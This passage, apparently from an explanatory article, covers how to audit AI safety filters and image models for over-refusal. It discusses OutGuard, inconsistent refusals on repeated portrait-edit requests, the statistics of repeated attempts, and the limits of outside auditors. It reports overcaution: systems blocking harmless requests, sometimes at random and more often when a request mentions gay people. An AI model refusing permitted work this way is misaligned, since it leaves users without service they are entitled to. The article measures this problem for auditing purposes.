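The OutGuard paper argues that guards that check only the request cause much of the over-refusal, because they don't consider whether the model would have answered safely. For example, a model might respond to a dangerous question with a warning. The paper's guard, OutGuard, tries to predict from the model's internal activations whether the answer will be harmful.

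This changes what counts as a false positive. If the policy bans a request, an input filter is right to flag it, even if the model would have declined politely. Li and Zhan would count the same block as over-refusal, because the model's response would have been harmless. A developer therefore can't directly compare the false-positive rates of the two kinds of guard. A guard like OutGuard may also develop new false-positive clusters whenever the company updates the model whose activations it reads.

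### When the same request gets different answers

Most of the methods rely on a system treating the same request the same way every time. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold normally does this, but a complete image system may not, because a language model can produce a differently worded decision on each run and the generator can produce a different picture for the output filter to check.

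In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave two image models 1,002 AI-generated portraits and asked them to make each person look like a member of a particular ethnic group and look gay or straight. They sent identical requests up to five times. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image was more consistent and almost never refused.

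These refusals aren't clearly false positives, since Datta and colleagues worry that such edits reinforce stereotypes. But the results matter for auditing a filter through repeated requests. The OpenAI model received the same instructions for portraits from three collections, but the share of requests it refused on all five tries was 16.6%, 24.4% and 29.9%, so something about the pictures affected the refusals. The model also refused more often when the request mentioned gay people than when it mentioned straight people.

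Counting only requests that fail all five attempts can hide a serious problem. A system that blocks a harmless request 70% of the time will block all five attempts only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Most users won't try five times, so to estimate what they experience, an auditor should report the average share of attempts blocked.

Random variation also makes the effects of edits harder to detect. Suppose a system blocks each of 400 portraits with a probability of 30%, both before and after an edit that has no effect. In about 168 of the pairs, the system will block one version but not the other. With that much variation, an edit would need to change the FPR by roughly six percentage points for McNemar's test to find a statistically significant effect. In the earlier example, re-rendering the portraits changed only 16 verdicts, so a change of about two points would have been enough.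 Running each version several times and comparing the average block rates recovers some of the lost precision, but takes several times as much compute.

### What an outside auditor can test

Developers have several advantages over outsiders:

| What helps an audit | Developer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's scores | Can record them | Has them only if the interface returns them, as Microsoft's did for The Guardian |
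| The layer that blocked a request | Can find it in the logs | Usually has to guess |
| Real flagged content | Can search it, within privacy rules | Needs public labels, such as Bluesky's |
| The size of a slice in real traffic | Can measure it | Can't measure it directly |
| Internal activations and gradients | Can read them for the company's own models | Has them only for openly available models |

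An outsider who sees only the classifier's final result can still usefully compare labelled groups, run Domino, use DASH-LLM's web search, or edit images with a placebo edit as a control.

These tests measure over-refusal by the whole system, so a failed request may not be a classifier's mistake. Dai and colleagues faced this ambiguity when Nano Banana 2 returned no image. According to Zhang and colleagues, distinguishing guard blocks from model refusals without access to the system's internals is a separate research problem.

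An outsider also may not know when the company changes something. If the company updates a filter halfway through a two-week audit, a difference between portraits tested in different weeks could come from the update. The auditor can guard against this by testing the groups in random order and repeating a fixed set of a few hundred harmless requests every day. A sudden change in the results for that set would show that the early and late parts of the audit are not comparable.

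The number of requests grows quickly because the auditor has to repeat each one. Testing 30 slices of 200 images, with five requests per image, takes 30,000 requests. That is a small number for a developer with direct access to the classifier, but an outsider may have to pay for a generated image every time the system does not refuse.

Companies' own figures are a poor substitute when they cover only a whole test set. OpenAI's GPT-4o image system, for example, wrongly refused 0.7% of realistic prompts. If one slice made up 1% of the realistic prompts and the system wrongly refused 30% of that slice, the slice would account for 0.3 of the 0.7 percentage points, but the total would still look low. In a test set of 1,000 prompts, the slice would have about ten prompts and three refusals, which would be easy to dismiss as chance.
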